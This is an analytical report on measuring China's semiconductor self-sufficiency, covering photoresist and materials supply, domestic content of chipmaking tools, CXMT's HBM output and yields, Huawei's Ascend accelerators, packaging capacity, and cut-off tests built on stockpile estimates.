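Chinese firms are also starting to make photoresist ingredients. 观研报告网 reports that the chemical company 八亿时空 completed China's first hundred-tonne-scale line for KrF resin in July 2025, and that another company, 威迈芯材, opened a 100-tonne plant for resins and light-sensitive compounds in April 2026. Foreign resist makers can also depend on Chinese suppliers. According to TrendForce, Xuzhou B&C became in 2012 the only non-Japanese supplier to JSR, one of Japan's largest resist makers.

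The same problem arises one step up the supply chain from wafers, in the very pure polysilicon that wafer makers melt down. Silverado finds that Chinese wafer makers use more Chinese polysilicon than their foreign rivals, who buy mainly from plants in the United States, Germany and Japan. It doesn't report how much of the Chinese makers' polysilicon is Chinese, so the wafers counted in the 45% figure contain an unknown amount of foreign silicon.

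A supply shock in 2026 showed how far up the supply chain a dependence can lie. TrendForce reported in April that Japanese resist makers relied on the Middle East for more than 40% of their naphtha, an oil product used as a chemical raw material. The Strait of Hormuz had been effectively closed since early March. A chip factory that bought all its resist from Japan was therefore exposed to the disruption even if it imported nothing from the Gulf.

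### Foreign parts in a domestic machine

If a Chinese company assembles a machine, a localization rate counts the machine's whole price as domestic, no matter who made the parts. An etching machine, for example, removes material with a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Pumps keep its chamber nearly empty, valves control the gas flow, power supplies create the plasma, and ceramic parts hold the wafer and protect the chamber walls. Inspection machines and scanners also need precise optics.

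To correct for this, multiply the imported share of the parts by the parts' share of the machine's price, and subtract the result from one:

domestic content = 1 − (imported share of parts × parts' share of price)

Suppose a Chinese etching machine sells for $5 million and 40% of its parts by value are imported. The 14 listed Chinese toolmakers had a gross margin of 41.8% in 2025, so their production costs were about 58% of the price. At that margin, if production costs were all parts, the machine's parts would cost $2.9 million, of which $1.16 million would be imported. Domestic content would then be 77% of the price, or 60% of the parts alone. The 77% is the share of the money that stays in the country, while the 60% is closer to the share of the hardware that is made there.

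The same correction applies to a national average. The table uses 2025 rates from Yole Group and from the trade body CSIA, as reported by van Gerven. It also uses the estimate that Chinese firms supplied about 13% of the equipment that factories in China have bought since 2017.

| Starting figure | As published | Parts only (× 0.60) | Whole price (× 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yole Group, 2025 | 23.2% | 14% | 18% |
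| CSIA, 2025 | 35% | 21% | 27% |
| Equipment bought since 2017 | about 13% | 8% | 10% |

The 40% imported share of parts is an assumption, and the true share surely differs between a cleaning tool and an etcher. A proper average would correct each type of tool separately and weight the results by sales. Domestic parts also contain foreign parts. If 20% of their value is imported, the imported share of all parts rises from 40% to 52%, and the machine's domestic content falls from 77% to 70%.

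Foreign machines contain Chinese parts too. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* finds that other countries' exports increasingly include Chinese components, which makes the dependence hard to detect. If Chinese parts were 5% of the value of the foreign machines China buys, Yole's corrected rate would rise from 18% to about 22%.

Nobody appears to have published what share of their parts Chinese toolmakers import, but there is data to base an estimate on. TechInsights' *Substrate Processing Equipment Shipments* (2025) tracks unit shipments and prices of critical subsystems by type of tool, drawing on more than 160 suppliers. An analyst who knew how much those suppliers sold to Naura and AMEC could divide that figure by the two companies' spending on parts.

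Like the trade indices weighted by money, domestic content can miss a part that is cheap but essential. It should therefore be reported with a count of the parts for which no factory has approved a domestic replacement. The three stages for materials also apply to parts.

Parts matter for imported machines too. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese factories had upgraded older ASML scanners with second-hand components. Since its October 2025 investigation, the committee has argued that export controls must cover components as well as finished machines. A ban on components would hurt Chinese toolmakers directly, and a localization rate of 100% would not reflect that risk.

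### How long stocks keep

A factory can protect itself with a stockpile only if the material lasts. Photoresist typically keeps for six months to a year in cold storage. Polishing slurries have similar limits because their particles clump, and underfill and some packaging films must be kept frozen. Silicon wafers and inert gases such as neon keep for years, as do most pumps and ceramic parts, though rubber seals age.

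Shelf life limits how much resist a factory can usefully stockpile. If a resist lasts nine months and reaches the factory two months after production, a stockpile can cover at most seven months of use. Qualifying a replacement takes two to three years, which would leave a gap of 17 to 29 months. The real gap would probably be shorter, because a desperate factory would accept a less proven resist and lower yields, and some domestic products are already partway through testing. It would still be much longer than the gap for wafers, since a rich buyer could store years' worth of wafers.

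Outsiders can estimate stocks from trade data, since whatever a country imports or makes and does not use must be stored or thrown away. If factories use 100 tonnes of a chemical a month and buy 130 tonnes a month for a year, they end up with 360 extra tonnes, or 3.6 months of use. Resist expires, so if purchases stay well above estimated use for longer than its shelf life, a growing stockpile cannot explain the difference. Either factories are using more than the analyst thinks, or they are throwing resist away.

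### Restrictions in both directions

In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of EUV resist, high-purity hydrogen fluoride and a film for displays. Korean chipmakers kept producing. They replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride with Korean supplies within months, because it is a simple chemical that needs careful purification. For EUV resist, Samsung turned to a Belgian plant part-owned by the Japanese company JSR. This got around the restriction, but Samsung still depended on Japanese know-how that Korean suppliers could not quickly replace.

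China faces the same risk. DIGITIMES's *China expedites photoresist localization to reduce Japan reliance* describes successive anti-dumping probes and export controls by China and Japan on rare earths and key chip materials. A full Japanese cut-off would be harder for China to evade than the one Korea faced, because the four large Japanese resist makers hold over 70% of the world market and Tokyo could press their foreign plants to comply.

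Other countries also depend on China for materials. Besides dominating the supply of gallium and rare earths, China supplies around 60% of refined germanium, by the usual estimates, and it has required licences to export both gallium and germanium since 2023. Rhodium Group reports that China has since tightened controls on critical minerals and processing technologies, and extended them to products that other countries make with Chinese materials. The number of products for which China accounts for more than half of world exports rose from 192 in 2021 to 315 in 2024.

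Gallium goes mainly into power, radio and optical chips, and logic dies contain hardly any. Logic dies do contain germanium, in a silicon-germanium alloy that speeds up some transistors, but each wafer needs so little that a modest stock would last a long time. Rare earths may matter more, because the motors in scanners and many other machines use rare-earth magnets and some polishing slurries use cerium oxide. Analysts can measure each dependence as they would China's dependence on resist, by comparing the months of stock with the months needed to qualify another source.

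The two sets of dependences do not cancel out in a measure of independence. China's control of gallium may discourage Japan or the United States from cutting off China's photoresist supply, but if they did so anyway, SMIC could not use gallium in place of photoresist to print chip layers.

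## How can self-sufficiency in memory and packaging be measured?

A country that makes its own logic dies still needs memory to supply them with data and packaging to connect the two. The usual industry statistics are a poor measure of self-sufficiency in either. In the second quarter of 2026, the Chinese company CXMT earned 10% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and computers, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), three non-Chinese companies earned nearly all the revenue.

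Revenue is not a good measure of how much DRAM a company makes, because it also rises with prices. 王 (2026), in *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储*, reports that CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about eight times what it had been a year earlier. But Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT shipped only 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, while its prices rose by 57%.

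### How a memory stack is made

HBM starts as DRAM on a 300 mm wafer. The factory etches narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) describes them as 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 deep. Technicians test the wafer, glue it to a carrier to keep it from breaking, and grind it down to about 50 micrometres, which exposes the other ends of the copper. They then cut it into dies.

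Next, a machine stacks the good dies, usually eight or twelve, on a base die that carries signals between the stack and the accelerator. Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time with heat and pressure. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which is faster and removes heat better. The manufacturer then tests the finished stack.

CXMT is reportedly copying SK Hynix's method, though Wang and colleagues consider this unsettled. If so, CXMT needs its own compound, because SK Hynix has an exclusive deal with the Japanese firm Namics for the compound they developed together. Zakaria cites unconfirmed Chinese reports that CXMT buys from a domestic company, Huahai Chengke, and expects the two companies to need years of joint work to reach a high yield.

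### Why a DRAM line is not an HBM line

CXMT had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues think only 5,000 of those were for HBM, and expect 30,000 out of 350,000 at the end of 2026.

One reason is equipment, since an ordinary DRAM line doesn't need to etch deep vias, fill them with copper, or thin and stack dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not yet built out the tools to convert its lines.

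The other reason is that HBM yields fewer bits per wafer than ordinary DRAM. The vias and the wide interface take up space on each die, and more of the dies fail. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. At that ratio, CXMT's 30,000 HBM wafers would be 9% of its wafers but only about 3% of its bits.

Ordinary memory is also more profitable at the moment. CXMT had an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost all of it from ordinary DRAM, and its HBM would earn much less. If CXMT sought only profit, it would make very little HBM. Wang and colleagues therefore include government pressure in their forecast, which rises to 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

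Claims about how many HBM stacks China could make differ greatly from claims about how many it does make. Patel and colleagues wrote that China could produce tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. The arithmetic is about right, but it assumes tools, yields and a decision by CXMT that did not exist at the time.

### Counting good stacks

The basic measure of HBM supply is the number of working stacks a year:

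good stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

Wang and colleagues estimate CXMT's yield on eight-high HBM3 at about 35% for dies and 70% for stacking. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend 910C packages work. The table applies these three yields in turn to 100 DRAM dies.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Yield | Dies still in working products |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM wafer | Defects, cells that are too slow | 35% | 35 |
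| Stacking | Cracked or warped dies, bad bonds | 70% | 25 |
| Accelerator packaging | Bad joints, damage to dies or stacks | 80% | 20 |

A single published "yield" could be any of these numbers or a product of them, so it means little until somebody names the stage.

Stack height affects yield too. If eight layers give a stacking yield of 70%, each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time, and twelve layers would give 59% at the same rate. Wang and colleagues also expect taller stacks to have lower yields because they are harder to cool and bond.

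A count of stacks should come with the capacity and bandwidth of each one. Bandwidth is the amount of data a stack can deliver per second:

bandwidth = number of data pins × speed per pin ÷ 8

A standard HBM3 stack has 1,024 data pins, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second, for a total of 819 gigabytes per second. HBM3E has the same number of pins but runs them at more than 9 gigabits per second, reaching about 1.2 terabytes (TB) per second. HBM4 doubles the number of pins and delivers at least 2 TB per second.

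A memory stack may not perform as well as its generation name implies. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, according to one of Reuters' sources. This fits Zakaria's analysis, which found that the DRAM process CXMT used in 2025 was good enough only for HBM3. Bandwidth per stack, measured by a customer, is a better guide than the generation name.

Zakaria expects the limits to tighten later. Micron used multi-patterning to keep older scanners in use for several DRAM generations, and CXMT can probably do the same. HBM4 also works better with a base die from an advanced logic factory. CXMT could make the base die on a DRAM process instead, but this would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. HBM4E would be difficult for China because of both the DRAM and the base die.

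### Two million stacks or seven million?

Forecasts of CXMT's HBM output in 2026 differ by a factor of more than three. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected about 2 million stacks, while the researcher Erich Grunewald expected about 7 million.

The later SemiAnalysis wafer and yield figures that Wang and colleagues published in June 2026 let us calculate what each number requires. An HBM die covers roughly 120 mm², so about 530 fit on a wafer, enough for 66 eight-high stacks if nothing failed. At an overall yield of 24.5% (35% × 70%), a wafer gives about 16 good stacks.

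| Assumption about 2026 | HBM wafers | Good stacks at 24.5% yield | Yield needed for 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 wafers a month all year | 360,000 | 5.8 million | 29% |
| Steady rise from 5,000 to 30,000 a month | 210,000 | 3.4 million | 51% |
| Same rise, counting only wafers that become accelerators by December | about 110,000 | 1.8 million | 96% |

The last row uses Epoch AI's five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend, so only wafers started by the end of July can go into an accelerator finished in 2026.

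So forecasts for the same factory, with the same yield, can be either 5.8 million or 1.8 million stacks, depending on how the forecaster accounts for production over the year. The 2 million figure fits the last row, and a forecaster could reach 7 million by applying the December rate to the whole year and assuming a yield just under 30%. Reaching 7 million any other way would take either many more wafers than SemiAnalysis thinks CXMT has or a yield far above what Chinese makers have achieved. Die size matters less, since dies of 100 mm² would raise every figure in the table's third column by about a fifth.

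As a check, Epoch AI's model projects that domestic HBM will supply about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, at four stacks each. It assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese maker modeled at a tenth of CXMT's volume. At an 80% packaging yield, CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million stacks for accelerators finished that year. Epoch AI also reports that its two timing assumptions together cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A quarter of 5.8 million is 1.45 million, close to the 1.4 million above.

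The evidence therefore suggests that Huawei could finish 2 million accelerators in 2026, or slightly fewer. Seven million is closer to the figure that the same wafer forecast implies for 2027, which is about 6 million after the five-month lag. The estimates for 2026 differ mostly over how early in the production ramp that year falls.

Analysts often convert stacks into Ascend 910Cs, which use eight each.

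| Good stacks | 910Cs if every package works | 910Cs at 70% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250,000 | 175,000 |
| 7 million | 875,000 | 613,000 |

Patel and colleagues say that 2 million memory stacks are enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At eight stacks per 910C, 250,000 would take all 2 million even with no packaging losses, and 300,000 would take 2.4 million. At a 70% packaging yield, each finished 910C uses an average of 11.4 stacks.

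The 910C is used here only to express memory output as a number of chips. Its older HBM2E came from Korea, and Epoch AI assigns CXMT's output to the 950DT, which needs half as many stacks as the 910C. Two million stacks would be enough for 500,000 950DTs before packaging losses.

### What CXMT's listing and its HBM3E show

CXMT's share sale in Shanghai in July 2026 gave outsiders their first good look at its accounts. About 99% of its 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM, according to Wang and colleagues, which leaves at most about $86 million for HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses for smuggled HBM, that would buy about 360,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes. CXMT's HBM production in 2025 was therefore very small, which is consistent with the estimate of 5,000 wafers a month at the end of the year.

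The listing is much weaker evidence about the future. Wang and colleagues found no HBM project in the prospectus, which divides 29.5 billion yuan between production line upgrades and DRAM research. But TechNews' *長鑫存儲上市募資 579 億人民幣！推進下一階段 DRAM 與產能布局* (2026) reports that some of the money would go to HBM3 research. Both could be right, since a general DRAM research budget can pay for HBM.

CXMT has more money than its plans require. It expected to raise about 57.9 billion yuan at the offer price (China Securities Journal, 2026), nearly twice its planned spending, and forecast a profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. A company that fears American sanctions also has good reason to leave HBM out of a public document. Orders for via-etching and stacking tools would be far better evidence of whether CXMT intends to make HBM.

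Later in the year, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to start limited production within two months, so the earlier output was probably samples.

Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. If that figure counts finished stacks, CXMT has done about as well on HBM3E as Wang and colleagues assumed it would on HBM3, which is easier to make. If it counts only dies, a 70% stacking yield would reduce the yield of finished stacks to 14–21%. Either way, a production line that starts in November or December adds almost nothing to the number of accelerators Huawei can finish in 2026.

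Prices are another measure of independence and are hard to fake. Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost Chinese buyers several times the normal price, a premium they would not pay if domestic HBM were plentiful and good enough. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their accelerator prices by 20–50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. If the HBM premium shrinks while the export controls stay in force, domestic supply is probably catching up, though more smuggling or weaker demand would also shrink it.

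### Huawei's way round the shortage

Huawei has responded by making two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies and different memory. The 950PR, which was in mass production in early 2026, has no HBM. Epoch AI infers that it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, based on its bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. The 950DT has four HBM stacks.

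| Accelerator | Memory | Capacity | Total bandwidth | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 8 stacks of HBM2E | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Probably similar to LPDDR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | none |
| Ascend 950DT | 4 stacks of custom HBM | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 stacks of HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1 TB/s |

The substitute gives the 950PR half the bandwidth of the 910C and 40% of the bandwidth of the 950DT. How much this matters depends on the task. When a language model reads a prompt, the accelerator processes many tokens (words or parts of words) in a single pass, so arithmetic is usually the limit. When the model writes its answer, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token. If each token requires reading 80 GB, the 950PR can write at most 20 tokens a second for each user, compared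 with 40 for the 910C and 50 for the 950DT. Serving many users at once raises the total output but not the speed each user gets.

Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for reading prompts and the 950DT for writing answers. If 80% of the dies work, one wafer would hold nearly 2,000 GB at the density Ahmad and Wagner inferred for CXMT's phone memory. The 950PR's 128 GB of substitute memory would then take about a fifteenth of a wafer. The four stacks in a 950DT take about a quarter of a wafer, almost four times as much, and the 96 GB version has less capacity than the 950PR.

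Slower memory can be suitable for reading prompts, although Patel and colleagues dismissed it in 2025 as unsuitable for leading language models that use modern reinforcement learning, or for serving users on a large scale. Nvidia sells an accelerator, the RTX Pro 6000, with the same memory bandwidth as the 950PR and the same peak arithmetic speed at low precision. But a data centre with only 950PRs would serve large models slowly, so the 950PR reduces the need for HBM but does not remove it.

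A substitute should count toward self-sufficiency for the tasks it does well, and the simplest way to do this is to publish output in bandwidth as well as in units. In Epoch AI's forecast, the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators but supplies only about 31% of their combined memory bandwidth. Accelerators with Chinese memory of either kind account for 66% of the units and 56% of the bandwidth.

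The 950DT needs 1 TB per second from each memory stack, as much as Nvidia gets from HBM3E in the B300. If CXMT could deliver only standard HBM3 speeds, four stacks would give 3.3 TB per second, about 18% less than Huawei's specification. Wang and colleagues think that Huawei and CXMT will close this gap with a custom design that departs from the industry standard. A buyer could check whether they have by measuring the accelerator's memory bandwidth as soon as it ships.

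A count of 950DTs that doesn't separate the 96 GB and 144 GB versions could misstate memory use by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI thinks the 96 GB version uses eight-high stacks and the 144 GB version twelve-high ones. With the stacking yields above, the larger version uses 1.8 times as many good DRAM dies but has the same bandwidth.

### Packaging capacity

Packaging the accelerator is a separate job from stacking the memory, though the same companies often do both. The relevant measures are the number and size of interposers, the number of bonding machines, the supply of substrates, and the share of finished packages that work. No public figures appear to exist for China's capacity in interposers or in substrates for accelerators, so outsiders can at best calculate how much of each a given output would need.

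In the 950DT, for example, the two logic dies and four memory stacks cover nearly 1,300 mm², and with input-output dies and gaps the interposer might be 40 mm square. About 30 interposers of that size fit on a wafer. At an 80% packaging yield, making a million accelerators a year would take about 42,000 interposer wafers, or 3,500 a month. That is small compared with SMIC's total output, and interposer wiring is coarse enough for older production lines.

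Making large interposers is the harder part. A scanner prints at most about 850 mm² at a time, so the factory has to join two or more exposures to make a larger interposer. Epoch AI reports that TSMC plans packages of 5.5 times that area in 2026 and 14 times in 2028. Capacity in wafers a month doesn't show whether a factory can make interposers that large, so it should be reported with the largest size the factory makes at a good yield.

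Yield will matter more as Huawei's packages grow. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser than its current one, so Epoch AI expects most of the planned fourfold performance gain from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970 in 2028 to come from larger dies or more dies per package. If 80% of packages work today, doubling the number of parts at the same success rate per part would reduce the yield to 64%. Each failure would also waste more logic and memory. Wang and colleagues describe traders who recover HBM stacks from partly assembled modules, but nobody has published how many stacks survive.

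Bonding machines probably don't limit HBM production. Making 2 million good eight-high stacks in a year at a 70% yield takes about 23 million die placements. If each placement takes 30 seconds and machines run 80% of the time, about 27 machines are enough. This fits Patel and colleagues' view that using older bonders, run more slowly, would not raise costs much.

Sources disagree about whether export controls cover the bonding equipment used for HBM. Zakaria writes that they do not, while Patel and colleagues say that they restrict the South Korean firm Hanmi's bonders for HBM3. Epoch AI lists hybrid bonders as uncontrolled, but those are a different type of machine, which joins copper pads directly without solder. If older bonders are good enough, the disagreement matters little for current HBM.

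A country can depend on foreign equipment even when no export control restricts it. Epoch AI lists Japanese companies as the leading makers of thinning machines, and the Dutch company Besi and the American company Applied Materials as the main suppliers of hybrid bonders. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last three months of 2025, up from about 27% between January and June. Chinese packaging is therefore becoming more capable but, for now, more dependent on a foreign supplier. The Chinese company Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026, which would count as being at the sample stage until a factory reports using it.

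Filling the vias with copper is the step most clearly under American control. Zakaria thinks China is probably already self-sufficient in etching the vias, thanks to machines from AMEC and Naura. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT can buy leading via-making machines from Japanese suppliers. Both can be true, because a factory may prefer a foreign machine even when a domestic one is good enough.

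Substrates are the boards under the interposer. As with other materials, the record should show how many substrates of the right size domestic makers deliver and where the insulating film in them comes from. An accelerator's substrate is much larger than a phone chip's and has more layers, so supplying phone substrates does not show that a Chinese company can make accelerator substrates.

### Why assembly share says little

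China looks strongest in packaging if the measure is market share. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are among the world's ten largest packaging companies, after decades in which foreign chip companies sent them assembly work. Most of that work is putting ordinary chips into ordinary packages, and revenue figures don't separate it from advanced packaging.

Suppose advanced packaging for AI accelerators is 10% of the world's packaging revenue, and a country has none of that business but a third of the rest. Its overall share is 30%, yet it cannot package any accelerators with HBM. If it then won a tenth of the advanced work, its overall share would rise by only one percentage point.

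Huawei packages its Ascend chips at scale. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make vias and stack dies for CXMT, and Wang and colleagues say that Tongfu has worked with CXMT for some time. The flash memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its products. Epoch AI counts all this as a relative strength but cautions that memory runs cooler and tolerates defects better than stacked logic.

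This division of labour makes double counting easy. If CXMT makes the DRAM dies and Tongfu stacks them, the two companies' announced "HBM capacity" may describe the same stacks. It is safest to count at the final test of the stack, and again at the final test of the accelerator.

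## How long could production continue if foreign supply stopped?

To estimate how long a country could keep making accelerators without imports, an analyst has to combine the measurements for lithography, design software, materials, memory and packaging. The same measurements can give 52% or 10%, depending on how they are combined. The analyst also has to include any stocks the country holds when supply stops, because they can hide a shortage for months or years.

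### Combining five layers

Suppose a country makes 100,000 accelerators a month with foreign help. The table's "as measured" column shows the share of its needs that domestic firms can supply in each layer. The next two columns each show the shares with a single layer raised by ten percentage points.

| | As measured | Better packaging | Better lithography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | 90% | 100% | 90% |
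| Design software | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Materials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Lithography | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **Average** | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| **Partial substitution** | 28% | 28% | 39% |
| **Weakest layer** | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The average treats the layers as substitutes for one another. This works for combining the output of two factories that make the same part, or for calculating how much money stays in the country, but not for inputs that do different jobs, because spare packaging machines can't print wafers. Huawei reportedly aims for 70% self-sufficiency across its supply chain by 2028, according to *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. If that 70% is an average, Huawei could reach it without any domestic lithography scanners.

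The weakest-layer method assumes that production needs inputs in fixed proportions, so the input in shortest supply relative to need limits output. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for example, needs two logic dies and four HBM stacks. A company with enough dies for a million accelerators but enough stacks for only 240,000 can make only 240,000. This is the best method for the first few months after a cut-off, when engineers have not had time to redesign anything.

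Over longer periods, engineers can replace part of a scarce input with more of something else. Economists describe how easily they can do this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ:

output = (mean of x^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *x* is each layer's supply as a share of need. A very large σ gives the average, and a σ close to zero gives the minimum. The table uses 0.5, which makes the formula

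5 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.1) = 28%

If σ were 0.2, the answer would be 15%. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of σ for AI accelerators. σ probably rises with time, since a factory that cannot change its process this month may be able to in two years.

Losing most of a cheap input can reduce output by far more than the input's share of costs if it is hard to replace. Hulten's theorem, a common shortcut, treats the damage from a small loss of supply as proportional to what buyers spend on the input. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that this shortcut breaks down for large losses of inputs that are hard to replace. If an input accounts for 1% of costs and has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.2, losing 10% of it reduces output by 0.13%, close to the 0.1% that the shortcut predicts. Losing 90% reduces output by 68%,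 compared with a predicted 0.9%. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that such effects tripled the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

Unlike quantities, yields multiply along a supply chain. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production as a series of tasks that must all go well, so the chance of a good product is the chances of success at each task multiplied together. Five steps that each succeed 80% of the time give a working product only 33% of the time. An analyst should therefore multiply the yields along each supply chain, then take the minimum of the quantities of good parts that reach the packaging line.

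### The cut-off test

In a cut-off test, the analyst assumes that foreign supply stops on a given day and calculates how long each stock would last:

months of supply = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly domestic production)

If domestic firms make at least as much as the factories use, the stock never runs out. The table shows hypothetical stocks for the same country. Quantities are in thousands of accelerators' worth, so 350 means enough HBM for 350,000 accelerators.

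| Input | Domestic production per month | Stock | Months of supply by the formula | Stock actually runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 50 | 150 | 3 | After month 3 |
| HBM | 30 | 350 | 5 | After month 10 |
| Scanner parts | 10 | 710 | 7.9 | After month 18 |
| Packaging parts | 90 | 60 | 6 | Never |

Design software is not in the table because factories don't use it up, and they can keep making chips that engineers have already designed.

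The formula gives the right date only for the input that runs out first. Once the stock of materials is gone, domestic materials allow just 50,000 accelerators a month. The factories then use less of everything else, so the HBM lasts ten months instead of five. Packaging parts never run out, because output falls below the domestic supply of 90,000 before the stock is gone. Output falls in steps:

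| Months | What limits output | Accelerators per month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Nothing | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 4–10 | Materials | 50,000 | 650,000 |
| 11–18 | HBM | 30,000 | 890,000 |
| 19–24 | Scanner parts | 10,000 | 950,000 |

Over two years the country makes 950,000 accelerators, 40% of the 2.4 million it would have made with imports. Output does not fall in the first three months, but by the end of the two years it has dropped to 10%, the level of the weakest layer.

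A quicker way to find the total is to add each input's stock to its domestic production over the whole period and take the smallest result, which also can't exceed normal output. Over 24 months, in thousands of accelerators, scanner parts allow 710 + 24 × 10 = 950, HBM allows 1,070 and materials allow 1,350. This shows which estimates deserve the most work. Halving the HBM stock would reduce the two-year total by 55,000 accelerators, while halving the stock of scanner parts would reduce it by 355,000.

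Domestic production has to mean production without foreign inputs. If the domestic HBM line depends on foreign scanners, its output will eventually fall too, so an estimate of 30,000 a month is too high for the later months.

### The stocks behind Huawei's 2025 output

Huawei has been using up stocks of foreign parts to make its recent accelerators. Teardowns and business records showed that it obtained logic dies from TSMC through an intermediary, and it bought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. CSIS estimated the size of both stocks in March 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). Patel and colleagues published larger figures that September. Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) and Epoch AI have since examined the question.

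| Estimate | TSMC logic dies | Foreign HBM | Expected to run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | Over 2 million | A year's production | HBM after about a year |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Over 2.9 million | 13 million stacks | HBM by the end of 2025, dies by June 2026 |
| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | Not given | 13 million stacks | Not given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Not given | Enough for 430,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, including HBM smuggled in 2025 | During 2026 |

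The two figures of 13 million stacks are probably not independent, since both studies convert them to 1.6 million 910Cs. However, Grunewald and Akula attribute all the stacks to Samsung, while Patel and colleagues attribute 11.4 million to Samsung and the rest to other suppliers.

TrendForce, summarizing the CSIS work, also says that about 75% of the 910Cs had already been through advanced packaging. That can't be right, because 750,000 packages would exceed the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make in all of 2025. The 75% is much more likely to be a yield, meaning the share of packages that work.

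By a rough estimate, a stock of 2.9 million dies could have supplied all the Ascends made in 2024 and 2025 without any dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Together these contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of the packages failed and wasted their dies, Huawei used about 2.6 million. SMIC did make some Ascend dies, so part of the stock probably lasted into 2026.

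Running out of stockpiled TSMC dies would matter less than the size of the stock suggests, because SMIC can replace them. The dies that Huawei needs in 2026 would take a small share of SMIC's advanced capacity, so domestic production could exceed use in the formula. There is no public count of the remaining TSMC dies. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that the older accelerator had sold out, which is consistent with a nearly exhausted stock, but strong demand could also explain it.

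HBM limits production because domestic makers supply only a fraction of what Huawei needs. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock of 13 million stacks to run out by the end of 2025, but their own production figures imply that it should have lasted longer. The Ascends made in 2024 and 2025 contain about 7.9 million stacks, at eight for each 910C and four for each 910B. Huawei would have used 10.5 million if a quarter of packages failed. That leaves between 2.5 million and 5.1 million stacks, depending on the failure rate, although Baidu and other buyers held some of them. Epoch AI's 430,000 910Cs would contain 3.4 million stacks, which is within that range. So the stock probably lasted up to a year longer than Patel and colleagues forecast.

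### Warning and smuggling

How long a stock lasts depends partly on how much warning the buyer had. The United States announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance on December 31. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, more than half of the stockpile. That is enough for 875,000 910Cs, more accelerators than Huawei made in 2025. Washington had also been signalling the controls for nine months, according to Grunewald and Akula. Equipment buyers often get more time, because Japan and the Netherlands may match an American rule six months later or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues. A cut-off test should therefore specify the notice period, because a test with no warning would show production stopping much sooner.

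In practice, some supply also gets through a cut-off. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on one route into China. Packaging firms bond Korean HBM to processors too weak for any data centre, and the packages travel to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Couriers take them to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp on the way. A Shenzhen broker said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

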